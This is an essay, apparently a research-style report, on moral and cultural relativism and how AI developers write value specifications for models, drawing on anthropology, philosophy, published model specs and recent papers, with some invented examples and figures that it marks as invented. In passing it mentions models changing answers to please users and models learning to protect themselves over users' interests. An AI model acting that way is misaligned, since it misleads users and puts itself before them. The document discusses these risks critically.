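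Herskovits argued that culture shapes people's hopes and moral values from birth, so individuals can develop only through their culture, and respecting individuals means respecting their culture. He added that "no technique of qualitatively evaluating cultures has been discovered", and that moral standards are relative to the culture they come from. A declaration based on one culture's standards would therefore apply less well to people from other cultures. He wanted the declaration to include a right to live by one's own traditions.

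He accepted that cultures have values in common, and complained that Westerners had overlooked a "hard core of similarities". But he distinguished universals, such as having some idea of right and wrong, from absolutes, which one culture declares binding on all, so Schwartz's circle of values would not refute his position.

*Anthropologists and moral relativism*, a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, identifies three arguments in the statement. The universalist argument is that some values hold for everyone, and that leaving other peoples alone is the best way to realise them. The political argument is that Europeans had behaved so badly that the rest of the world needed every available barrier against them. The relativist argument is that each culture has its own standards and should define its own members' rights.

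The first and last arguments conflict. If all standards are local, so is the standard that peoples should leave each other alone, and a nation that glorifies conquest breaks no rule of its own by invading its neighbours. The political argument is the most convincing because it relies on the record of colonial rule and not on a theory of morality. It justifies caution about intervening in other societies, but it doesn't show that criticism of them is wrong. The lack of a technique for evaluating cultures doesn't do much to support the authority of local values either, because it also prevents anyone from showing that a culture deserves respect.

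Julian Steward, an anthropologist at Columbia University, asked in a reply whether his colleagues really meant to approve of caste in India or racial caste in the United States. He added that young Germans had realised their personalities through the Nazi youth movement, which presumably no anthropologist wanted to respect. Herskovits had tried to allow for such cases by writing that "underlying cultural values" might be called on to restrain a state that oppressed its citizens or attacked weaker peoples. Steward called this "the fatal breach in the dyke", and asked what these values were and where anthropologists should draw the line. He also noted that the statement was itself a value judgment, although according to it science offered no basis for one.

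Some later scholars thought UNESCO had already answered Herskovits. It had asked intellectuals around the world about human rights and published 30 of their responses in 1949. Half a century later, defenders of human rights cited this survey as proof that every culture contained the principles behind human rights. Goodale found 22 more responses in the archives, along with many refusals to take part, and considers that conclusion implausible. The survey drew only 52 known replies, all from people UNESCO had invited, so it could hardly show what every culture accepts.

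### The declaration of 1999

The American Anthropological Association's members later adopted a very different text, the *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* (1999), which takes the Universal Declaration as its baseline and adds collective rights. Anthropology News' *AAA Committee for Human Rights Plans Third Declaration* (2014) describes the 1999 declaration as an implicit response to the 1947 statement.

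Like Herskovits, the drafters thought people need a culture to realise their humanity. But they gave the right to do this to individuals as well as groups, and limited it to activities that don't reduce other people's capacity to do the same. They held that the Association has a duty to protest if a society denies this opportunity to "any of its own members".

The declaration answers Steward by adopting a universal standard, everyone's equal right to take part in shaping their culture. Anthropologists can now use that standard to condemn caste without ranking Indian culture below any other. Someone who believes that birth determines each person's role would reject the standard, and the declaration doesn't prove them wrong.

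The American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* renews the association's 1999 commitment to human rights. The association wants these rights to apply equally to all people, and also says that no jurisdiction should impose its interpretation of them on another. These aims conflict when a government interprets a right so narrowly that some of its citizens lose it.

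### Thick and thin concepts

The British philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished *thin* moral concepts, such as "good" and "wrong", from *thick* ones, such as "cruel" and "generous". Thin concepts evaluate an action but describe very little about it, whereas thick concepts both evaluate and describe it. Calling the nurse *walang utang na loob*, "without a debt of gratitude", is a serious insult in Tagalog that describes how she has treated her aunt and condemns her for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Williams probably took the word "thick" from Ryle and Geertz, whose thick descriptions need not evaluate anything.

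Scanlon, an American philosopher, quotes Williams's observation that people who have acquired a thick concept can agree on whether it applies to a new situation. Such agreement is an advantage of local categories. Two Tagalog speakers with different politics may both recognise that ignoring a sick benefactor counts as *walang utang na loob*.

But a person can agree that a concept applies without accepting the judgement it carries. The philosopher Philippa Foot argued that some descriptions do commit us to an evaluation, so that anyone who admits a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect must also admit that it is rude. Her critics offered "lewd" as a counterexample, since a person can agree that a dance is an overt sexual display and see nothing bad about it because they reject the sexual morality behind the word. Similarly, the nurse could accept every fact about her training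 and know exactly what her neighbours will call her, yet deny that she is doing wrong, because she thinks a gift to a young relative creates no debt.

The American political theorist Michael Walzer also applied the terms "thick" and "thin" to whole moralities. He thought that each society begins with a thick morality, full of its own history, and that thin morality consists of what these moralities have in common. Law & Liberty's *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin* quotes his phrase for these common elements, "reiterated features".

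Walzer's example was the crowd that marched through Prague in 1989 with signs reading "Truth" and "Justice". Viewers abroad understood the signs immediately. *The Dangers of Walzer* quotes his explanation that the marchers meant something simple by "justice", starting with an end to arbitrary arrests, and objects that he was claiming to know what people everywhere understood. Walzer himself limited the agreement, noting that foreigners who would gladly have joined the march had no shared view of how Czechs should organise their health care.

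### What the word "fair" can decide

Suppose the nurse goes to Dublin and can send home €600 a month. Her aunt paid three-quarters of her training costs and an uncle paid the rest. A cousin paid nothing but has kidney disease. All three relatives agree that she should divide the money fairly.

| Meaning of "fair" | Aunt | Uncle | Cousin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | €200 | €200 | €200 |
| In proportion to what each paid | €450 | €150 | €0 |
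| According to need | €50 | €50 | €500 |

The word rules out some divisions, such as the nurse giving everything to her uncle because he complains the loudest. But it fits all three rows, in which the aunt's share ranges from €50 to €450.

Principles for AI have the same problem. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, discusses a review of 84 documents that found convergence on five principles, including justice and fairness. The reviewers also found substantial disagreement about what the principles meant and how to apply them. The problem arises when people accept the same word but would act differently. Gabriel does not object when they accept the same principle for different reasons. A Muslim and an atheist can both forbid torture, even though only one of them appeals to God.

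In practice, whoever applies the word then has to choose. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) draws on research by Buyl and colleagues into the preference judgments that developers use to train models. In many cases the principles conflicted or none was decisive, so the annotator, human or model, had to use discretion. Annotators sometimes disagreed even when all the relevant principles favoured the same reply. A company could therefore publish principles that everyone accepts and still train its model on its annotators' priorities.

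### Claims that imposed categories leave out

Imposed categories can prevent people from stating their claims. The Māori of the Whanganui River in New Zealand regard the river as an ancestor and a living whole. Between 1938 and 1962 the courts treated their claim as a question of who owned the riverbed. The Māori eventually lost, and winning would have given them only the riverbed. In 2017 Parliament recognised the whole river, from the mountains to the sea, as a legal person.

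An AI system whose only value categories were autonomy and tradition would likewise treat the aunt's claim on someone she once helped as mere attachment to custom.

The people who write such categories for AI also have unusual power. A judge who misunderstands a claim affects the parties to that case and perhaps some later ones, while a widely used model repeats the misunderstanding in millions of conversations. Gabriel warns that building a single moral doctrine into powerful technology, even a true one, could lead to domination because reasonable people would still reject it. He discusses a review of 84 documents in which the largest share came from private industry, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

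### Dissent within a culture

In April 1999 a gunman killed Samia Sarwar in her lawyer's office in Lahore. She wanted to divorce her violent husband, which her family considered dishonourable. Her mother had arrived with the gunman. The Peshawar chamber of commerce, which her father led, demanded action against the lawyers. Pakistan's Senate declined to pass a resolution condemning the killing.

A researcher could have produced an accurate account of *ghairat*, the Urdu counterpart of *qeirat*, by interviewing Sarwar's father and his colleagues, who were respected insiders and easy to find. Sarwar would have given a different account, but she had much more to lose by speaking.

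Her lawyer, Hina Jilani, was Pakistani too. The dispute was partly between Pakistanis, so an instruction to respect local values leaves open which ones to respect. This is a serious problem for moral relativism, at least the form that defines right action as whatever one's culture approves of. If the majority decides what a culture approves of, reformers are wrong by definition until they persuade most people. If smaller groups count as well, the nurse's family, profession and generation may each approve of something different.

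The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999) that special rights for cultural groups often strengthen men's control over women, especially at home. She wanted young women in particular to take part in negotiations about such rights, because older women often help enforce their group's rules. The philosopher Uma Narayan, who grew up in India, argued that people are selective about which changes they call a betrayal of their culture. For example, critics dismissed Indian feminists as Westernised while accepting many other Western imports.

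Outsiders' categories can still mislead. Abu-Lughod has argued that calling violence an "honour crime" blames a whole culture for what people elsewhere would attribute to an individual man. But one can reject the label and still side with Sarwar.

### Universal goods in local forms

Richard Shweder calls his position "universalism without uniformity". In a study he and two colleagues published in 1987, people in Bhubaneswar considered it seriously wrong for a widow to eat fish several times a week. They believed fish would arouse her sexual appetite and lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit. Americans generally saw nothing wrong with it.

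Shweder thinks there are many real goods, including personal freedom, duty to a community and spiritual purity, so he doesn't conclude that morality is merely local. He also thinks no society can fully achieve them all, which means several ways of ranking them can be reasonable. He can still criticise a custom that serves none of these goods or rests on a factual mistake. He has a harder time explaining why the widow should bear the hardship caused by a ranking that suits her in-laws.

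The philosopher Martha Nussbaum starts with the individual instead. She lists ten *capabilities*, including bodily health, practical reason and affiliation with others, and argues that every government should guarantee each citizen a minimum level of all ten. A capability is a real opportunity. Someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, but only the person fasting has the opportunity to eat. By this standard, a widow may give up fish for her husband's sake, as long as she could eat it without losing her home.

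Nussbaum states the capabilities in general terms and lets each society specify them. Germany, for instance, may reasonably ban antisemitic publications because of its history, while the United States protects them as free speech. But there is a limit to local specification. A society that defined "bodily integrity" in a way that let fathers beat their daughters would deny those daughters the capability.

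Nussbaum, like the economist Amartya Sen, whom Gabriel quotes on this point, doesn't treat contentment as proof that people's lives are going well, because people with few opportunities may come to expect little. The widow's silence therefore wouldn't count as consent. But Nussbaum also hopes that people from many traditions will agree on her list, and the philosopher Alison Jaggar objected that her method gives her too much say over whose agreement counts. If Nussbaum discounts the views of people who lack the capabilities, she excludes some of her critics before considering their objections. She could partly meet the objection by discounting only agreement or disagreement that people express under threat or without relevant information.

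### Principles that people could accept

Gabriel applies a similar idea to AI. He argues that developers should look for principles that people can accept as fair despite their moral disagreements, rather than the one true moral theory. He doesn't think each country's own principles are enough, because an oppressive practice may be popular in a country, countries with different principles may come into conflict, and AI systems operate across borders.

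He considers three ways to find shared principles. One is for developers to start with what people already agree on, and his main example is human rights. Rights against violence have wide support but give little guidance on what an AI system should aim for. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support.

Developers could instead ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose without knowing their own position or beliefs. People who didn't know whether they were the nurse or her aunt could agree, for example, that benefactors may ask for help but may not decide where someone lives. Anyone who then learned that they believed in lifelong debts would still be disappointed by this rule.

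The third way is democratic. If the nurse's three relatives voted on the table above according to their own interests, equal shares would beat each alternative by two votes to one. If the aunt's three adult children also voted, and sided with her, payment in proportion to contributions would win. The family can't use the vote to settle who should be entitled to vote. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) argues more generally that adding up people's views moves the moral judgment elsewhere, often somewhere less visible, rather than replacing it.

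Other responses to the problem disagree about how much fair procedures can help. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) conclude that neither crowdsourcing, training on human feedback nor training on a written constitution gives sufficient grounds for believing a model's answers to controversial moral questions, or makes those answers politically legitimate. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling reject "helpful, honest and harmless" as a complete standard and argue that alignment should mean treating people's claims fairly.

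*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that an AI system should keep moral disagreement visible, and that users should be able to tell whether it changed its answer for a reason or just to please them. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that models may use safe abstractions to avoid deciding whose interests must give way. For example, telling the nurse to "honour your family and follow your dreams" would be useless because it leaves that decision unmade.

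People also disagree about how to handle disagreement. Pamela Robinson (2023) distinguishes three methods: applying a moral principle, finding a compromise, and treating the pattern of opinion as evidence about what is right. She argues that choosing between them involves moral risk. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) adds that people disagree about whether moral reasons always outweigh reasons of law or politeness.

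Gabriel's proposal isn't neutral either, because it begins with the conviction that people are free and equal. Samia Sarwar's father might have rejected that premise. Gabriel can reply that any other starting point would allow some people to impose their values on others without having to justify it to them. That is a good reason to accept the premise, but it also depends on a moral judgment.

### What evidence could settle

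Many moral arguments rely on factual claims that researchers can test. If officials defend a rule about honour by saying that women support it, researchers could interview women away from their relatives, and again after they have their own income. A large fall in support would undermine the officials' defence. Researchers could also use medical evidence to test whether eating fish has the effect on widows that people in Bhubaneswar feared. Gabriel requires that people still endorse a principle after seeing it in practice. Researchers could check this by showing families how a model applied "fairness" to cases like the nurse's €600.

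Evidence can't establish whether women's support would make the rule legitimate. A man who believes God commands the rule would not give it up because a survey showed that women opposed it, and someone who believes a woman may divorce if she likes would not change their mind if nine in ten women disagreed.

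## What each position would write in an AI value specification

Developers have to write a specification before anyone settles which values have moral authority. Neither Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude nor OpenAI's Model Spec adopts any of the four positions outright.

### Culture in the published documents

Anthropic prefers judgment to rules. It uses "good values" to mean genuine care and practical wisdom rather than a fixed set of "correct" values, so its constitution for Claude doesn't rank Schwartz's values or describe Filipino ones. The constitution does ask Claude to respect norms that most people share, such as fairness and keeping commitments, and to avoid erasing the differences between traditions.

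Anthropic also distrusts narrow rules because a model may generalise from them in unintended ways. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the user, it might come to put protecting itself above users' interests. Similarly, a rule such as "remind Filipino users of their family obligations" could teach the model to judge what people owe others by their nationality.

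OpenAI (2025) gives more direct instructions. On most moral questions, it wants its models to describe laws, social norms and varying cultural perspectives without taking a stance, but they should say clearly that fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery, are wrong. One of its examples concerns the *jirga*, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. OpenAI approves of a reply that explains why communities value these councils and mentions human rights criticisms of some rulings, but rejects one that adds that modern courts should probably replace them.

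Two phrases in the same guidance leave open whose culture sets the standard. OpenAI asks for extra context when a model describes "less mainstream" traditions, but a jirga is mainstream to many of the people who use one. It also asks models to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. A view about family debts might be common in one district of Manila and rare among English speakers online, so the right proportion depends on whose acceptance counts.

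Both companies protect the user's own decisions, a value Schwartz calls self-direction. Anthropic wants Claude to respect users' right to decide matters within their own lives, and to weigh the interests of other people, such as the nurse's aunt, without taking instructions from them. But the two women might disagree about whether a debt to the aunt lies within the nurse's own life.

OpenAI attributes its approach to neutrality partly to scientific objectivity and deliberative discourse. Anthropic's constitution lists several of the company's staff and "several Claude models" as authors. By these accounts, neither company started from independent studies of several cultures, so in Berry's terms their categories are still imposed etics. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe further revisions to the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. The changes described mainly concerned teenagers,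 false premises and models' capabilities, and none concerned culture.

### Asking the public

Collective Constitutional AI was an earlier attempt to let the public write such a document. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Software grouped the participants by how they voted, and the organisers looked for principles that had support across the groups. About half of the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own principles. A model trained on the public's list did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias.

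Keeping the principles that opposing groups accept resembles the search for a derived etic, but all these groups were American. A principle about lasting debts to benefactors could enter only if a participant thought of it, and would survive only if people in other groups liked it too. The method therefore tends to remove principles that matter a great deal to one group and little to the rest.

OpenAI later gathered public input through a process called Collective Alignment, which it credits with several improvements to the Model Spec in September 2025. People who comment on an existing document can object to its categories, but they start from somebody else's text, as did the local researchers who added values to Schwartz's survey.

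### A request from Manila

The following example and its four specifications are invented. A man in Manila writes to a chatbot: "The Reyes family paid for my schooling. Now they want to borrow ₱100,000. Must I lend it?"

| Basis | Instruction to the model | What the model needs to know | How an evaluator scores the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | Name the values in conflict and follow the user's own order of priorities | How he ranks benevolence, conformity, security and self-direction | Does it cover both sides and fit his ranking? |
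| Ethnography | Don't infer the answer from his nationality; find out what has passed between him and the family | How they asked, who else knows, what a refusal would mean to them | People who know such families discuss it and record their disagreements |
| Local concepts | Consider whether this is *utang na loob*; if so, help him find a fitting return | Whether they helped freely, what they need, what he can spare | Do Tagalog speakers think it separates the cases they would separate? |
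| Derived etic | Recognise a lasting debt to a particular benefactor in any culture; apply local rules only if he seems to hold them | What such debts have in common across cultures, and where they differ | The same core questions everywhere, with local questions scored separately |

A reply based on dimensions might describe the request as a conflict between loyalty to people close to him and his own financial security. That would help him if he already knows his priorities. If the model has no information about them, a developer may be tempted to use the Philippine average, although the Philippines fitted Schwartz's scheme worst of the 49 groups.

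The ethnographic reply would be mostly questions. One or two might help, but a man who wants to answer the family tonight may give up if he is asked six. Evaluators should therefore also mark replies down for questions whose answers wouldn't change the advice.

The local specification could use Kaut's rule that benefactors ask only for what they need to distinguish a request for a loan to pay a hospital bill from one to buy a new car. A developer would also have to ask Tagalog speakers whether a loan counts as a return if the family pays it back. The model could apply *utang na loob* too broadly, since the man may consider his schooling a gift or may only want to know whether the family could sue him.

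A derived-etic specification would be the hardest to write today, because it depends on comparing such debts across independent local studies, which researchers have not yet done. Until they do, developers would have to guess what belongs in its "shared" category.

Evaluators could compare the specifications by using pairs of messages that differ in one fact. Suppose Tagalog-speaking judges agree that the advice should change in 24 of 40 pairs and stay the same in the other 16. These results are invented:

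| Specification | Changed when it should | Changed when it shouldn't | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 9 of 24 | 2 of 16 | 23 of 40 |
| Local concepts | 19 of 24 | 8 of 16 | 27 of 40 |

The local specification has the higher total score, but it also makes the model react to half of the irrelevant changes, which a developer who looked only at the total would miss. The test favours the local specification because the judges speak the language the concepts came from, and the test can't show whether the advice is good.

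### Costs and shared conversations

| Basis | Data | Small communities | Auditability | Stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | Questionnaires exist for dozens of countries | Surveys often miss them | Easy, with a few numbers to check | High if country averages stand in for users |
| Ethnography | New cases and judges for each setting | Good coverage, but only where someone does the work | Hard, because much depends on who judged | Low if the model really asks |
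| Local concepts | Research in each language | Poor where a dominant group's concepts stand in for theirs | Needs auditors who speak the language | High if the model assumes every member holds the concept |
| Derived etic | Several local studies, then a comparison | The shared part may fit; the rest needs local research | Easy for the shared part | Moderate, since a near match can hide a difference |

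Each position has different drawbacks when people from two cultures share a conversation. Suppose the man's Norwegian wife joins the chat, and the ₱100,000 would come from their joint savings. Value dimensions would give the couple common terms, but he might not recognise his debt under "benevolence". A specification built on Filipino concepts would describe his reason more precisely than hers, which could make his claim seem either weightier than hers or merely exotic.

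Writing a rule for every pair of cultures would be impractical, since 50 cultures make 1,225 pairs. A derived etic has an advantage here because the model could ask both partners whether help creates a lasting debt and then explain where their answers differ.

The Model Spec gives all user messages equal authority, and a later instruction overrides an earlier one it contradicts. This makes sense when one person changes their mind. In a shared conversation, a model that took the rule literally would follow whichever partner typed last. A better rule for the couple would let the model explain each partner's reasons to the other without treating either partner's instruction as the final decision about their joint money.

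### One model that adapts

The same model could be used with all four specifications, provided it can follow values it doesn't favour by default. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) call this ability steerability. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, they tested whether post-training weakens it. During this stage, developers shape the replies of a model that has already learned from a large body of text.

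The researchers used the two-option dilemmas from *CDEval* to train copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one end of a Hofstede dimension. They trained twelve copies of each model, one for each end of the six dimensions. They left all questions about work and family out of the training to see whether its effects would spread to new topics.

The copies soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions that didn't ask for a particular perspective. As training continued, they became worse at taking the other side when the researchers told them to. This happened with three common training methods, and on the work and family questions too. The decline came later in free-form answers. A model trained this hard towards individual choice might advise the man in Manila to refuse even after he had explained that he accepts the debt.

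A little mathematics explains why defaults narrow so quickly. A common method rewards a model for preferred replies and penalises it for moving away from its starting behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of a reply *y* is

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(β r(y))

where p₀ is its starting probability, r is its reward, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose two replies start out equally likely, and one earns a reward 0.5 higher because a slight majority of annotators preferred it. With β = 2, the model gives that reply 73% of the time. With β = 10, it does so 99.3% of the time. A small majority among annotators can thus become near-unanimity in the model.

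Dierking and colleagues examined the loss of steerability by asking the models which of two replies expressed a given view. The models usually failed to follow a view on the same questions where they failed to recognise it, so refusal explained only a small share of the failures. Training the affected Llama copies on recognition questions raised both recognition and steerability from near zero to over 90%, while the models largely kept their trained defaults. Some of this gain may have come from the similar wording of the two tasks.

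Developers could therefore choose a default and keep the model able to depart from it, as long as they test both. In the case of the man in Manila, they could show a model two replies and ask which one treats *utang na loob* as a bill. The experiment deliberately trained models towards one side, so it doesn't show how much steerability deployed models have lost. Its paired options also didn't allow for a compromise, such as the man paying a hospital bill directly.

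Dierking and colleagues also propose that developers set a target for how often each perspective should appear by default. In their theory, the resulting share of perspective *s* is

p(s) ∝ p_R(s)^(1−α) × q(s)^α

where p_R is its share after ordinary training, q is the target, and α, between 0 and 1, expresses how strongly the target counts. If ordinary training leaves one of two perspectives at 1% and the target is 50%, then α = 0.5 raises it only to 9%, and α = 0.9 to 39%. A practical version of the method moved a model closer to its target in two preliminary tests. But somebody still has to choose the target, and a man who asks one question gets one reply. Once he has explained his view of the debt, the model's ability to follow it matters more to him than the overall mix.

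### Local rules under a shared minimum

A company can adapt its model to a country, not only to individual users, while keeping some limits the same everywhere. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses local curricula and teaching methods. No local version may help with persecution or mass surveillance, for example.

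OpenAI wants local versions to reflect "cultural norms and values". Yet in its own consumer products, localisation may affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. Advice about a debt falls between tone and facts, because explaining why a loan might not count as a return goes beyond tone but needn't change any facts. OpenAI also promises to tell users when it omits something for legal reasons, which makes local censorship easier to notice.

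OpenAI lets businesses that build on its models override the default of neutrality. The maker of a family-advice app could therefore instruct the model always to side with benefactors, and users might not know about the instruction.

A South African counselling chatbot illustrates how hard it is to write good local rules. Its designers built *ubuntu*, an African philosophy often summarised as "I am because we are", into what the chatbot writes (Forane, Ezugwu and colleagues, 2026, *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue*). By contrast, *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) argues that ubuntu makes accountability communal rather than individual, and suggests that communities could share in overseeing AI systems.

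The researchers started with 5,711 exchanges from an existing dataset of cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. An OpenAI model then rewrote the counsellor's replies in five steps. It added ubuntu principles, simplified the English, replaced clinical terms such as "depression", and inserted Bible verses and African proverbs where it judged them suitable. They trained GPT-4o mini on the rewritten exchanges.

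This is what Enriquez called indigenisation from without. The researchers started with the therapy and then added local content. They acknowledge as a weakness that much of this content came from a model that had learned mostly from Western text. They also left the clients' messages as they were in the original dataset, so the chatbot learned to give adapted replies to unadapted messages. The ubuntu principles are inconsistent too. The paper describes its "3Cs" as control, commitment and challenge, but the chatbot's instructions list contentedness, competency and consciousness.

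Three psychologists rated samples of the rewritten data on a five-point scale. The ubuntu, simplification and terminology changes averaged 3.82 and the proverbs 3.86, but the Bible verses averaged only 2.36. The researchers had assumed that clients were probably Christian because most South Africans are. Inferring an individual's traits from a group's also misleads users of country averages. Here, a grieving Muslim might receive a New Testament verse.

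Forane and colleagues attribute the low rating to secular norms in Western psychology and treat the rating as support for adding religion. That explanation is less convincing because two of the psychologists they worked with have a background in African psychology. No rating could count against the adaptation if high ratings support it and low ratings show that it is needed.

The researchers tested the system on invented cases, and no patients have used it. In one conversation, the user asked, "Didn't you just ask this question?" The ratings are modest evidence that psychologists accept some of the adaptations, but there is no evidence yet that the chatbot helps anyone.

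### Separate national models

A country can also commission its own version of an AI model or build one itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* relays a report that OpenAI is working on a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates that speaks the local dialect. According to one source, the UAE wants it to follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. A national version can thus turn "local values" into the government's values, even though Emiratis who disagree with their rulers are just as local.

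In July 2026, Portugal released AMALIA, a publicly funded model whose weights, data and code anyone may inspect. It was trained on 5.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of selected web text in European Portuguese. But Google's Gemma model generated most of the Portuguese examples used to train it to follow instructions, so even a country's own model can have foreign influences.

People may assume that such a model is the best tool for studying what Portuguese speakers value. Pita (2026), in *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments*, tested this by having AMALIA decide whether 748 Reddit posts expressed the moral foundation of authority. It first judged each post using the whole definition. It then answered separate questions, which Pita combined by a fixed rule:

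authority = (D and (A₁ or A₂)) or A₃

D means that the post refers to an authority or the social order. A₁ is a stance on obedience, A₂ is a judgment of a power-holder's conduct or legitimacy, and A₃ is a stance on hierarchy, tradition or order as values. A post that only mentions the president meets D but doesn't count, because it contains none of these stances or judgments.

The table shows agreement with human annotators as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. Missed cases and false alarms both lower it.

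| Model | Instructions | Whole definition | Separate questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMALIA (9 billion parameters) | Portuguese | 0.711 | 0.359 | 0.352 |
| AMALIA | English | 0.654 | 0.186 | 0.468 |
| Llama-3.3 (70 billion) | English | 0.770 | 0.649 | 0.121 |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | English | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.028 |

With Portuguese instructions, AMALIA came within six points of much larger models when it used the whole definition, but it achieved only about half of that performance with the separate questions. Pita concludes that it often reached the right answer through surface cues, such as moral outrage near the name of someone powerful. AMALIA may also be bad at answering the separate questions. In the main test, it found an authority or the social order in only 17.9% of posts, although at least one annotator had marked about half of the collection as expressing authority.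 Pita accepts that the questions may be too fine-grained for a model of this size.

The comparison can't show that national models are worse, because AMALIA was also by far the smallest model. It didn't test AMALIA's advice or values either. Another model had rewritten the posts from English into Portuguese, and they kept the labels given to the originals. The category "authority" comes from an American theory, so neither the category nor the opinions were originally Portuguese.

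The audit is easy to copy because it took about €30 and 90 minutes of human reading. A developer could split *utang na loob* into similar questions, such as whether the Reyes family helped freely and whether the man accepted their help, and check whether a model's overall judgment agrees with its separate answers. Tagalog speakers would have to approve the rule first, and they might not agree on one, since de Castro and his critics disagree about help given in expectation of a reward.
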